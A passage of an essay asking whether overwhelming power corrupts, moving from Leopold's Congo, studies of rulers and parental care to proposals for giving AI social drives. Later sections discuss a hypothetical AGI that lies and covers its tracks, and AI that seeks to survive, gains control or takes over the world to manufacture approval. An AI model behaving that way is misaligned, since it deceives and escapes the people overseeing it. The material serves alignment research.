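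### Distance, racism and profit

The comparison holds Leopold's upbringing and temperament constant, but Belgium and the Congo differed in much more than their constitutions.

Distance from the victims explains at most part of the cruelty in Leopold's Congo. Sympathy needs attention, and Leopold, who never set foot there, never had to watch a soldier cut off a child's hand. Distance doesn't explain the conduct of the men who did the cutting, or of officers like Léon Rom, a captain in the Force Publique who reportedly edged his flower bed with more than twenty human heads. One soldier told a Danish missionary not to take a killing to heart, because "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber." The Belgian state, which took over in 1908, governed from just as far away, yet Bueno de Mesquita considers its rule a significant improvement, though still bad. Leopold also chose to stay away, like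 the participants in laboratory dictator games who could have clicked a button to learn how their choice would affect a stranger but didn't.

To test whether racism explains Leopold's brutality, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the independent Congo for 32 years from 1965 and renamed it Zaire. Mobutu was African and belonged to the same ethnic group as many of his subjects. Like Leopold, he relied on a small circle of supporters and stole on an enormous scale, and there was more torture under him than in most African countries. His rule shows that a ruler can treat the Congolese terribly without being racist, but racism may still have made Leopold worse. By Bueno de Mesquita's own estimates, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands, and contempt for Africans could account for part of that gap. Bueno de Mesquita accepts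 that racism may have contributed and argues only that institutions mattered more.

He also argues that home governments at least modestly restrained other European colonists. Hochschild's evidence counts against this. In the rubber forests of neighbouring French territory, private companies used similar methods, and Hochschild reports that the population fell by roughly half, as it did in Leopold's Congo. France had an elected parliament at the time, but its members answered to voters in France.

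Profit explains the timing, because worldwide demand for rubber grew during Leopold's rule. It also makes the two countries harder to compare. Leopold received much of the money from Congolese rubber, whereas he gained little if a mill in Ghent made its children work longer, so he gave up much less money by showing restraint in Belgium. A selfish man with a little sympathy, equally strong for Belgians and Congolese, might have behaved as he did.

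These explanations can all be true. Profit gave Leopold a motive, distance and racism can weaken sympathy, and for more than twenty years nobody with the power to stop him did so. Any kindness he felt towards Belgian workers did not protect Congolese villagers.

### How Leopold lost the Congo

The villagers had no way to remove Leopold, but people in Europe did. Edmund Morel, who worked for a shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back with little except weapons. Since the Congolese were getting almost nothing in return, he concluded that they were slaves. Morel, missionaries and a British consul, Roger Casement, publicised the abuses, and by 1908 world opinion and the Belgian parliament had forced Leopold to give up the territory. Bueno de Mesquita adds that Leopold gave it up only once people knew he was terminally ill and his backers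 could no longer count on him to reward them.

Leopold seems to have cared about his reputation throughout. According to Hochschild, he presented the colony as a humanitarian crusade against the slave trade, paid journalists to defend him, and had the Congo state's records burned before the handover. He may have done this because he wanted admiration or only to protect his income. In either case, the prospect of disapproval led him to conceal the abuses much more than to stop them. Outside opinion had an effect because it persuaded the Belgian parliament, which had the power to take the colony from him. Belgium still paid him 50 million francs, officially in gratitude for his sacrifices.

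### Leaders who died and kings who inherited

One king can't show how rulers in general respond to power. Economists have studied many more rulers, but they asked whether it matters to a country who is in charge, which is a different question.

Bad times often bring down a leader, so a change in economic growth after he leaves may have nothing to do with him. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office, 28 by assassination. They excluded the assassinations, which may result from a crisis, and analysed the 57 natural or accidental deaths for which they had growth figures.

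For each death, they compared average growth in the *T* years before it with average growth in the *T* years after it. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more than usual. In their model,

variance of the change = 2*σ*²/*T* + 2*θ*²(1 − *ρ*)

where *σ*² is the variance of ordinary yearly fluctuations, *θ* is the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better, and *ρ* is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. If leaders made no difference, *θ* would be zero and only the first term would remain. Jones and Olken found considerably more variation than that, which implied that *θ* was about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, an economy that grows at 3.5 percent instead of 2 percent ends up about 16 percent larger.

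The deaths of autocrats affected growth, most strongly where no parties or legislature had opposed them, but the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. However, the method can't identify which individual leaders were good or bad. Easterly and Pennings (*Leader Value Added*, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

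In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Most had inherited their thrones, so they hadn't needed talent to gain them. The study measured the monarchs' ability using grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods had given in 1913. But Woods also graded how well each state did, and he may have thought a king clever because his country prospered. The study therefore used inbreeding, which lowers intelligence on average. Europe's royal families didn't know this and often married their relatives, so inbreeding gave some countries less able kings roughly at random.

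Carlos II of Spain was slightly more inbred than the child of a brother and sister. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, whose parents were only distant cousins, was a capable king, and Spain did well under him. Across all the monarchs studied, a ruler whose ability was one standard deviation higher enlarged the state's territory by about 16 percent and its urban population by about 14 percent.

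These effects appeared only where monarchs were largely unconstrained. Where parliaments or other institutions substantially limited their authority, their ability made almost no difference. The evidence for this contrast is weaker, because inbreeding predicts ability only weakly among constrained monarchs, and a simpler analysis that ignored inbreeding found the same pattern for territory but not for urban population.

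Neither study measured kindness. Growth figures don't show who got the money or who was in prison, and a king who seized his neighbour's cities would have scored well on both territory and urban population. When Woods graded how well states did, he considered the general condition of the people, but also the army and national prestige. He tried to leave moral qualities out of his grades for intellect.

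The studies show that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when nobody constrains him. This fits the idea that power lets people act on dispositions they already have, and it counts against a very literal reading of Acton. If absolute power made every ruler equally bad, it would matter little which one a country got. But large differences between rulers don't show whether the average one is good or bad. Unconstrained kings could differ greatly in ability and still nearly all be cruel.

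A researcher could test this more directly using an earlier book in which Woods graded hundreds of royals for their moral qualities. The researcher could compare monarchs who inherited power with those who seized it, and constrained monarchs with unconstrained ones. If the heirs to unconstrained thrones were also unusually cruel, the explanation could not be that power attracts ruthless people. The grades would be the weak point, because Woods relied on historians and court biographers, whose leniency towards kings Acton had complained about.

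### Hubris syndrome

In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a personality disorder in people who did not have one before. They thought it most likely in leaders who have had overwhelming success and have held power for years with few constraints, and they expected it to fade once those leaders no longer held power.

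Owen and Davidson listed 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome, including contempt for advice, loss of contact with reality, reckless impulsiveness, and a belief that one answers to history or God rather than to colleagues or the public. This last belief replaces real critics with an imagined judge who will probably agree with the leader. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they identified it in George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

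However, the study is weak evidence that power changes people. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and public conduct and did not examine the leaders. Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to diagnose public figures they have not examined. It adopted the rule after more than a thousand psychiatrists told a magazine in 1964, without examining Barry Goldwater, that the presidential candidate was unfit for office. Owen also had political views about some of his subjects, and he led a rival party while Thatcher was prime minister.

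It is also hard to tell from a distance whether a leader acquired a trait in office. Very confident people are more likely to become prime minister, and a long career gives them more chances to make a spectacular mistake. After they leave office, they can no longer start wars, so they may seem to have recovered. A better test would have raters score each leader's private letters without knowing whether he wrote them before, during or after his time in power.

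Hubris is different from cruelty. Chamberlain was badly overconfident about his ability to deal with Hitler, but he wanted to prevent a war. All five leaders also faced elections and a hostile press, so if power did change them, it was far less than overwhelming power.

### Rulers who seem to have stayed decent

Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, as a man whom power didn't spoil. The case for Lee rests mainly on Singapore's results. Farnam Street (2016) describes how Singapore grew within a generation from a poor port into a global financial centre with one of the world's highest incomes per person. Bueno de Mesquita, who expects most autocrats to loot their countries, names Lee as a civic-minded exception.

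Lee's need to win elections can't fully explain his conduct, because his party held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981 and voters posed little immediate danger. But he had other reasons to govern well. *The True Story of Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore* (Li and Yaw, 2020) describes his system as the result of long factional battles, so he had come to power among serious rivals. Singapore also had almost no natural resources. Leopold could get rubber by terrorising villagers, but international banking can't be run that way. Lee needed educated people to work willingly and foreign companies to trust his courts, and both could go elsewhere.

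Lee was also much harsher towards opponents than towards the public. His government held Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician, for 23 years without trial and restricted his freedom for another nine. Lee may have been sane, and he doesn't seem to have looted the country, but sympathy apparently did little to restrain his treatment of Chia.

Danny Hillis, in *The Honest Authoritarian* (2026), contrasts Lee, who held on to office for decades, with George Washington, who gave up command of a victorious army and later left the presidency after two terms. Washington is good evidence that some people who could keep power don't want to. Yet he also held hundreds of people in slavery, and he had far more power over them than over citizens. When Ona Judge, one of the people he enslaved, escaped in 1796, he spent years trying to get her back. His will did provide for freeing the people he owned.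 He may have given up office partly because other free citizens would admire him for it, but most of them didn't think less of a man for pursuing a runaway slave.

Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the Roman Empire from 161 to 180, is a better example of restraint through an internalised standard. In the *Meditations*, notes he seems to have written for himself, he told himself not to turn into a Caesar and to act as a disciple of Antoninus, his adoptive father and predecessor. Antoninus was dead and could neither reward nor punish Marcus. This looks much like the mechanism in Byrnes's example of Alex and Hugh, in which an admired person's imagined opinion governs what someone does.

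The historian Cassius Dio, who was a boy when Marcus Aurelius ruled, wrote that Marcus stayed the same from first to last. When the general Avidius Cassius rebelled in 175 and his own officers killed him, Marcus refused to look at the severed head and asked the senate not to execute any senators who had been involved. He evidently didn't show mercy out of fear, since mercy towards rebels is risky.

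But Dio was a senator, and Marcus treated senators best. According to Dio himself, Marcus wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, a people who lived beyond the Danube. He also ruled an empire full of slaves. His standard was strict, but he had learned it from other Roman aristocrats, and it protected outsiders no more than theirs did.

Marcus Aurelius's son Commodus, who inherited the same powers at eighteen, became notorious for cruelty and was murdered by members of his own household. If we can trust the sources, the two men used almost unlimited authority very differently. Marcus had spent more than twenty years as heir under a man he admired, while Commodus had grown up knowing that he would be emperor. Their different paths to power and their temperaments may both have mattered.

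A few decent rulers are enough to refute the claim that great power always corrupts. But we can't infer from them how often it does, because people remember Marcus Aurelius partly for being unusual.

### Rulers were never safe

None of these rulers had overwhelming power. Even autocrats depend on small groups of supporters, as the Hoover Institution notes, and the dictator's dilemma keeps them from fully trusting those supporters.

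In *Killing Kings* (2011), Manuel Eisner examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. He found that 22 percent died violently, through accidents, battles or killings, including about 15 percent who were murdered. That is roughly one murder for every hundred years of rule. At that rate, a king who reigned for twenty years had about an 18 percent chance of being murdered.

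In the study, the most common motive for killing a king was the succession, as when Enrique killed his half-brother Pedro I of Castile and took his crown. Killings by rival rulers came next, followed by killings in revenge for a rape, a murder or an insult. Only the threat of revenge gave a king much reason to treat people well, and mainly those close enough to kill him. The other threats gave him reason to watch his brothers and neighbouring rulers, but they made a peasant in a distant province no safer.

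An agent with overwhelming power would have no such fears, which could make it better or worse than human rulers. It would not need to strangle its brothers, shoot officers who might be plotting, or make an example of a village to discourage revolt. If most tyranny is a response to danger, a ruler whom nobody could threaten might be quite mild. But it would also lose any restraint that came from needing supporters, and exposure by a shipping clerk who had looked at the cargo could not force it to give up a colony.

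Some evidence suggests that safety alone doesn't make rulers kinder. Bueno de Mesquita reports that autocrats who survive their first two years become much harder to remove, and he expects them to govern worse after that because they no longer have to imitate democrats. If fear were the main cause of bad rule, they should govern better as they became safer. But a ruler can be safe without feeling safe. Stalin had already defeated his rivals when his police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, yet he still seems to have seen traitors everywhere. We therefore can't infer from the history of nervous rulers how a ruler who knew he was invulnerable would behave.

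Leopold's position in the Congo is more informative, because the villagers were no threat to his life or to his throne in Brussels. His men were brutal mainly because he wanted rubber, so his safety from the villagers did not protect them. But he still needed the villagers to collect the rubber. An agent that had no use for people's work would lack Leopold's reason to enslave them. It would also lack any material reason to keep them alive, so their safety would depend on whether it cared about them.

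## Care for infants and treatment of animals

Humans already have something close to overwhelming power over babies and farm animals. Most parents get up several times a night for a three-week-old baby, but most people also eat chicken without thinking about the hen.

According to the second premise, social drives act only when a person attends to others, depends on their opinion and risks exposure. Parents care for babies even though babies' opinions can't affect them, which counts against the premise. The treatment of farm animals supports the premise, or at least its claim about attention.

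### What sets off parental care

In 1943, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a young creature. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults*. They altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features and showed them to 122 students. The students found the exaggerated faces cuter and felt more inclined to care for those babies.

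Crying is a more urgent trigger for care. In *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 new mothers in 11 countries. In every country, mothers tended to pick up their crying babies, hold them and talk to them.

Hormones make parents more responsive to their young. A female rat that has never had young usually avoids pups for several days before she begins to mother them. When Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt (1972) gave such rats blood from rats that had just given birth, the recipients began mothering within a day. Lee Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 men in the Philippines and found that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers.

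The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule of 1964 explains how a drive to care for the helpless could spread:

*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *r* is how closely the two are related (one half for a parent and child), *B* is the benefit to the child and *C* is the cost to the parent, both measured in surviving descendants. Selection favors care when the benefit to the child is more than twice the cost to the parent. The formula for sharing meat in a hunting band, *p* × *L* > *g*, depends on the chance of discovery and on what the others could do in response. Hamilton's rule includes neither, so it applies just as well when the child is completely powerless.

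The urge to care for an infant doesn't seem to depend on anyone seeing or remembering the care. A mother alone with her baby at night goes to him when he cries, even though she knows he won't remember whether she came quickly.

However, parental love may be separate from the sympathy drive. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suspects that love has its own brain circuit. If so, parents' devotion shows that evolution can produce a drive that works even when one side has far more power, but ordinary sympathy for a friend or a stranger might still depend on the balance of power.

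Parents have rarely been as unobserved as a mother alone with her baby at three in the morning. *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, a paper on mood disorders around childbirth, cites a study of the !Kung in which someone other than the mother responded to nearly half of the recorded cries, either with her or alone. Among the Hadza, people other than the mother held newborns 85 percent of the time in the first days after birth. Many people would therefore have noticed a neglectful mother. Helpers may have needed some pressure too. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that in species that raise their young together, groups sometimes punish members who don't help.

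### Where parental care stops

Hamilton's rule gives no reason to make sacrifices for a stranger's child, because genetic relatedness (*r*) is close to zero. People do adopt children and love them, because they can't sense genes and respond instead to a face, a cry and months of closeness. But most parents still put their own children far ahead of everyone else's, and a ruler who loves his sons may rob a province to provide for them.

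Care can also fail under hardship. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy bred a dog that had 16 pups. *Maternal Instincts* (Dowling, 2003) reports that the mother kept pushing the smallest pup away, however often Hrdy put it to the teat. Hrdy has argued that human mothers make such decisions too. A child needs about 13 million calories to reach adulthood, and for most of prehistory no mother could supply them alone. Scientific American's *Our nature is nurture* summarises her view that a hunter-gatherer mother who gets too little support may abandon or kill her newborn. Other great apes raise one infant at a time. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* explains that a human mother, by contrast, often has older children who still need food, so she has to weigh one child against another.

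According to Smith College's *Mother and Scientist who Evolved*, Hrdy thinks every female mammal has innate responses to babies, but these don't guarantee equal commitment to every offspring. Contact seems to matter a good deal. Hrdy describes a harsh policy at a charity hospital in nineteenth-century Paris, which forced destitute women to stay with their newborns for eight days. The share who then abandoned their babies fell from 24 to 10 percent, although the women were as poor as before.

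An agent with overwhelming power would presumably have plenty of resources, so it would not have to choose between two hungry children. But it might care about other projects, and people could get in the way of them.

Finally, parents override their children's wishes, as they must when a toddler tries to drink bleach. Treating an adult this way is oppressive. Byrnes points out that sympathy often leads people to give others what they themselves would like, as when a sociable aunt throws a surprise party for a shy nephew. Children eventually grow up and can argue back or move out, but people in the care of a far more capable agent would never gain that independence.

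### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed that AI should have something like maternal instincts. He presented the idea at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Matt Egan reported for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (2025). Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doubts that people could keep a much smarter system submissive. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already suggested looking to parents, grandparents and other carers, as she explains in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*.

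Hinton still held this view in 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he told a Toronto audience AIs must care more about us than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones.

A very capable AI might be able to remove its own instinct. Hinton responded to this problem in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, he said, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer without it.

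A baby's crying reliably gets him looked after only if his mother cares about him. If she only wanted the noise to stop, earplugs would work as well as feeding him, and so would a pill that made crying sound pleasant. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explains a mother's care partly by the fact that she can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. An AI with only that aversion would have a motive to remove the aversion. Designers would have to make the AI want people to be well, which is harder than making it dislike signs of distress.

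Critics have raised several other objections:

- *The instinct is not automatic.* Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity From Evil AI*, notes that many women don't feel an immediate bond with their baby and that attachment often develops over time. This makes the instinct harder to copy, but an AI that learned to care could be as safe as one that cared from the start.
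- *It depends on biology.* The philosopher Paul Thagard's criticism, which TechCentral.ie endorses, is that maternal instincts are bound up with human chemistry and physiology. Nobody knows how much of that an AI would need. Blood from a new mother changed how the rats behaved, but perhaps software could produce the same change by other means.
- *It would cost people their dignity.* The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that the idea was "the wrong way to frame it" and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if the technology worked perfectly.
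- *It can turn into domination.* In *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a mother of two writes that the instinct fades, sometimes overnight, and that some mothers disguise control as concern. She would rather model AI on relationships in which people rebuild trust after breaking it.

Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, also favours collaboration between humans and AI. But a commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* points out that human relationships work partly because people have roughly equal individual power. Collaboration is therefore a less convincing model than parenthood for an agent with overwhelming power.

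Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* describes LeCun's plan to give AI systems fixed objectives, including empathy, subservience to humans and simple rules such as not running people over.

The word "control" also overstates what a baby can do. He can get milk by crying, but he can't decide where the family lives. Babies are also good at triggering their mothers' instincts, because those who failed to were more likely to die. Humans have had no comparable chance to adapt to an AI.

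### A small test of learned care

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) built a tiny simulated world to study how an AI could learn to care. A "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves. People sometimes get thirsty, and the child must bring them water within two steps. The water may be poisoned. The child also has its own task, which earns it a reward.

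The child learns to score how acceptable each action is for the person affected:

*g* = 1 − *C*

where *C* is the smallest amount of harm that the child can be sure of not exceeding if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. An action normally needs a score of at least ½, and the child may choose freely among those that pass. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Giving the water scores 0. Continuing with its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to help, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1, so the child must do that.

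The rule is a veto, so no reward can make a forbidden action permissible, just as no price would persuade the mother to sell her child. Multiplying the child's reward by the score would be less safe. Suppose helping is worth 3 to the child and scores 1, while ignoring the person scores 0.2. The child would then ignore the person whenever doing so was worth more than 15.

Protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Balogh also proved that if a learner's goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, changing which outcomes count as harmful doesn't affect what it learns, so care has to come from outside the learner's own goal.

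The guarantees depend on a correct model of a world with only 27 kinds of situation, and on nobody tampering with the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, so Hinton's most important claim remains untested. Balogh also takes for granted who deserves care, by using a list of harms that covers every person in the simulated world, whereas humans have no such list.

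### The meat paradox

Another commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* suggests that the best example of a weak creature steering a far more intelligent one is the house cat, which gets its way largely by exploiting maternal instinct. LeCun similarly observes that parental instincts extend to cute or helpless animals, even ones people might otherwise eat.

Many people who would pay a vet £2,000 to save a cat also eat pigs that spent their lives indoors on concrete. Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the *meat paradox*. People can reduce the discomfort of this conflict by believing that the animals they eat don't think or feel much.

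In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals* (2010), Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt obliged to show concern for fewer kinds of animal and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef lowered their ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly, by reducing their moral concern.

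In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues reported three further studies. In the first, 71 people rated 32 animals and attributed less mind to those they considered more edible (a correlation of about −0.4). This might only mean that people prefer to eat simpler creatures. In the second, 66 meat eaters attributed less mind to an animal after reading that it was going to an abattoir than after reading that it was going to another field to graze. In the third, 128 people wrote about how an animal becomes meat while expecting to taste either meat or apple afterwards. Those expecting meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind, and those who lowered them more felt less bad.

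Habit can't fully explain such results. Boyka Bratanova and colleagues (2011) described a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea to participants who had probably never thought about the animal. Those who read that the locals ate it thought it less able to suffer. Whether humans had killed it made no difference.

Evidence about animals' minds doesn't always correct the bias. Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told people that an animal was highly intelligent. This increased their concern for tapirs and an invented alien species much more than for pigs, which they ate.

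Most of these samples were small, and participants may partly have been giving answers that justified eating meat. Qirui Tian, Denis Hilton and Maja Becker (2016) ran larger studies with French and Chinese participants and got less uniform results. In the first, with 520 people, reminders of slaughter lowered the French participants' ratings of a cow's mind but not the Chinese participants'. In the second, with 518 people, reminders that beef comes from an animal lowered both groups' ratings. These reminders also made people less willing to eat beef, so some participants seem to have dealt with the discomfort by giving up a little of the benefit of eating meat.

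### Who receives sympathy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes an explanation for why people can feel sympathy for a cat but not a pig. In his account, the inborn detectors that signal "this is a person" reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria. Between those extremes, responses differ among people and cultures, and can change within one person. Someone who regards bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading an article or finding that her friends have started to worry about them.

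Experiments with meat fit this account. Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle (2016) found that people felt more empathy for a roast pig, and were less willing to eat it, when its head was still attached. Replacing "pork" and "beef" on a menu with "pig" and "cow", which also makes the animal harder to overlook, had a similar effect.

People can also sympathize with things that don't warrant it, such as teddy bears. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient.

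Byrnes also thinks people switch off their sympathy to avoid discomfort, and each of the ways he lists has a counterpart in meat eating. Shoppers don't think about the animal, or they regard it as a machine that merely reacts. They may think a chicken doesn't matter, or trust the picture of a sunny meadow on the packet. Farmers may come to see a fox or a rat as an enemy.

Byrnes is puzzled that anyone looks at suffering at all. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion. Anxiety can also force attention onto a problem, and love makes people want to be near the sufferer. If he is right, sympathy relies on the approval drive to keep people looking. A powerful agent that stopped caring about others' approval could lose much of its sympathy, even though its sympathy drive hadn't changed.

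People do much the same to other people. In *Not Quite Human* (2006), Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla had participants read about mass killings, including British colonists' killing of Aboriginal Australians. Participants attributed fewer distinctively human emotions to the victims when they read that their own group was responsible. Psychologists call this *dehumanisation*, or regarding people as less than fully human. The participants' dehumanisation could not have caused the killings, which had already happened, but it could make the next killing easier.

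Hume expected compassion to protect creatures too weak to resist us. Parental care shows that a caring drive can do this, but farming shows how easily people exclude such creatures from their sympathy when they gain something by hurting them. People can do this without malice, as most people who eat chicken don't hate chickens. Similarly, in August 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel said that the models were "not evil" but "amoral" and were just trying to complete their goals, as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*.

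An agent far more intelligent than humans might not even need to deceive itself about human minds. Hinton remarked in Tenerife that people think themselves cleverer than chickens and therefore deny them rights. People who eat chickens may underestimate what the birds feel, but such an agent could be right that human minds are much simpler than its own. Whether it then cared less about people would depend on what its sympathy responded to, since a mother's love for her baby doesn't depend on his intelligence.

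## Building AI with social drives when it would be far stronger than people

Evolution determined what triggers human sympathy, and most people feel it strongly when they see a baby's face but feel little for a hen. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would determine this, because they would write its reward function. They could include drives for sympathy and approval, adjust them, and leave out drives that make powerful humans dangerous. But nobody has built a brain-like AGI or knows how to write this reward function.

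### The scenario

Byrnes works at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build AI of this kind. He doesn't recommend building it, and in an online comment he calls brain-like AGI "a threat model, not a plan". He wants to know what to suggest if somebody builds it anyway.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a scenario in which a research group has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built an AGI that pursues its reward ruthlessly, lying and covering its tracks. The programmers know this and ask for advice. Their system is already powerful, and they could easily make it much stronger. Training such a system takes so little computing power that governments could hardly keep track of who was doing it. Other groups will have their own within a year or two, perhaps within months, and campaigns to pause AI have already failed.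 Byrnes thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, if a brain-like AGI needed enormous data centres, it might depend on people for years, and the evidence about managers and ministers would be more relevant to it. In Byrnes's scenario, social drives would have to work under much harder conditions.

Byrnes concentrates on the reward function because he thinks it is the best place for programmers to intervene. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses his picture of a brain in which one part learns and another steers the learning, and agrees that studying the steering will yield some of the most useful ideas for alignment. But the steering may work in humans partly because of the people around them. *Alignment is social* says the basic alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people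 to act for others' good, and criticises AI research for concentrating on individual preferences. Byrnes also warns against simply copying human instincts, because they have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

### Each drive at full strength

The sympathy drive makes an agent want people to feel good, however that comes about. A neighbour with this drive brings soup because he can't do much more. A superintelligence could strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips, or it might kill everybody and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The four premises about overwhelming power imply that sympathy will stop working, but in these scenarios it works perfectly, and power removes the limits on the harm sympathy can cause.

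The approval drive has its own dangers, including the brainwashed admirers described earlier. Suppose people ask an AI how to protect the world from other AIs. If the AI wants to please them today, it will tell them whatever sounds convincing. Experts already disagree about such plans, so a wrong plan can evidently convince some of them. If the AI wants them to be pleased in the long run, Byrnes expects worse, because it could secure their approval by taking over the world and altering their minds.

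Byrnes hopes the two drives together would be safer than either alone, because the pride and respect for others' wishes that come from the approval drive could stop a sympathetic AI from forcing pleasure on anybody. His optimist argues that the right balance must exist. An extremely strong sympathy drive would override everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should be useful without being ruthless. The pessimist mostly accepts this, but points out that nobody knows where the range is.

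The range may also move as the AI gains power. Let *s* be the strength of the sympathy drive, and suppose that

- an ordinary act of help gives someone 5 units of pleasure and costs the AI 1 unit of effort, so the AI helps if 5*s* > 1
- forcing pleasure on someone costs the AI 100 units of pride, and the most it can force on anyone is 50 units of pleasure, so it refrains if 50*s* < 100.

With these invented numbers, any *s* between 0.2 and 2 gives a helpful AI that respects people's wishes. If the AI learned to alter brains and could force 5,000 units of pleasure on someone, it would refrain only if *s* were below 0.02, which is too weak to make it help anyone. Greater power would probably make helping easier too. If the effort of helping fell to 0.01 units, the safe range would be 0.002 to 0.02. But if the designers had set *s* at 1, after careful tests while the AI was weak, it would now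 be fifty times over the limit.

A designer could avoid this by capping how much any one person's pleasure counts, or by adding a veto, like the rule in Balogh's simulation, on actions that disregard people's wishes. But a veto protects people only if the AI correctly recognises what they want and whose wishes count.

### What a designer could change

The rough formula for Byrnes's circuit is reward ≈ *f* × *a* × *v*, where the sign of *f* depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Programmers could make *f* always positive, so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's suffering and never wanted to pick a fight. Byrnes doesn't think this would make it a pushover, because it could fight a bully out of sympathy for the victims. Such an AI should also be less likely to take revenge on people who failed to respect it.

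However, the human circuit reads other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, and leaving a major emotion out of an AI might interfere with that. Byrnes considers giving the AI a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter on his paper suspects that friendship and enmity develop from the same processes, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them.

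Byrnes would leave out several other drives, including the wish to feel feared, which gives powerful people a reason to be cruel. He also sees no use for play, loneliness or love in alignment. But he concedes that if an AI ended up in charge, the future might permanently lack anything missing from the AI's values, and a future without laughter or love would be a serious loss.

The change most relevant to power would be to *a*, the arousal that another person causes. In humans, *a* seems to depend partly on what that person can do to us. Programmers might be able to set it to the same high value for everybody, so that the AI responded as strongly to a helpless person as to a dangerous one. If Byrnes's account of arousal is right, this would remove one of the main ways power weakens human sympathy. But it wouldn't stop the AI from forcing pleasure on people or manufacturing their approval,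 and might make both more tempting.

Programmers could also choose whose approval the AI cares about. Byrnes imagines the AI watching many videos of people, which could develop sympathy but not a wish for approval. To develop that wish, it would need to talk with live humans, solve their problems and see that they were pleased. Face-recognition software could make the AI care about particular people's reactions. Byrnes notes that parents have no such control and "watch helplessly" as their teenagers come to admire terrible people.

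A sensible designer would have the AI seek approval from frank, fair-minded judges, which few rulers have. But if only a dozen people's approval counted, the approval drive would give the AI no direct reason to care what anyone else thought, and the AI could keep the dozen happy while mistreating the rest. The commenter who doubts that friendship and enmity can be separated also worries that the AI's concern might fade with geographical or ideological distance. If concern fell with the square of distance, someone ten times as far away would count a hundredth as much, and if it fell with the fourth power, a ten-thousandth as much. Leopold's concern for his subjects dropped roughly as steeply as the fourth power between Belgium and the Congo.

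The designer also has to decide whether the AI should care directly about animals. Byrnes tentatively thinks it should care directly only about people, and should treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly want that when it requires no sacrifice from them.

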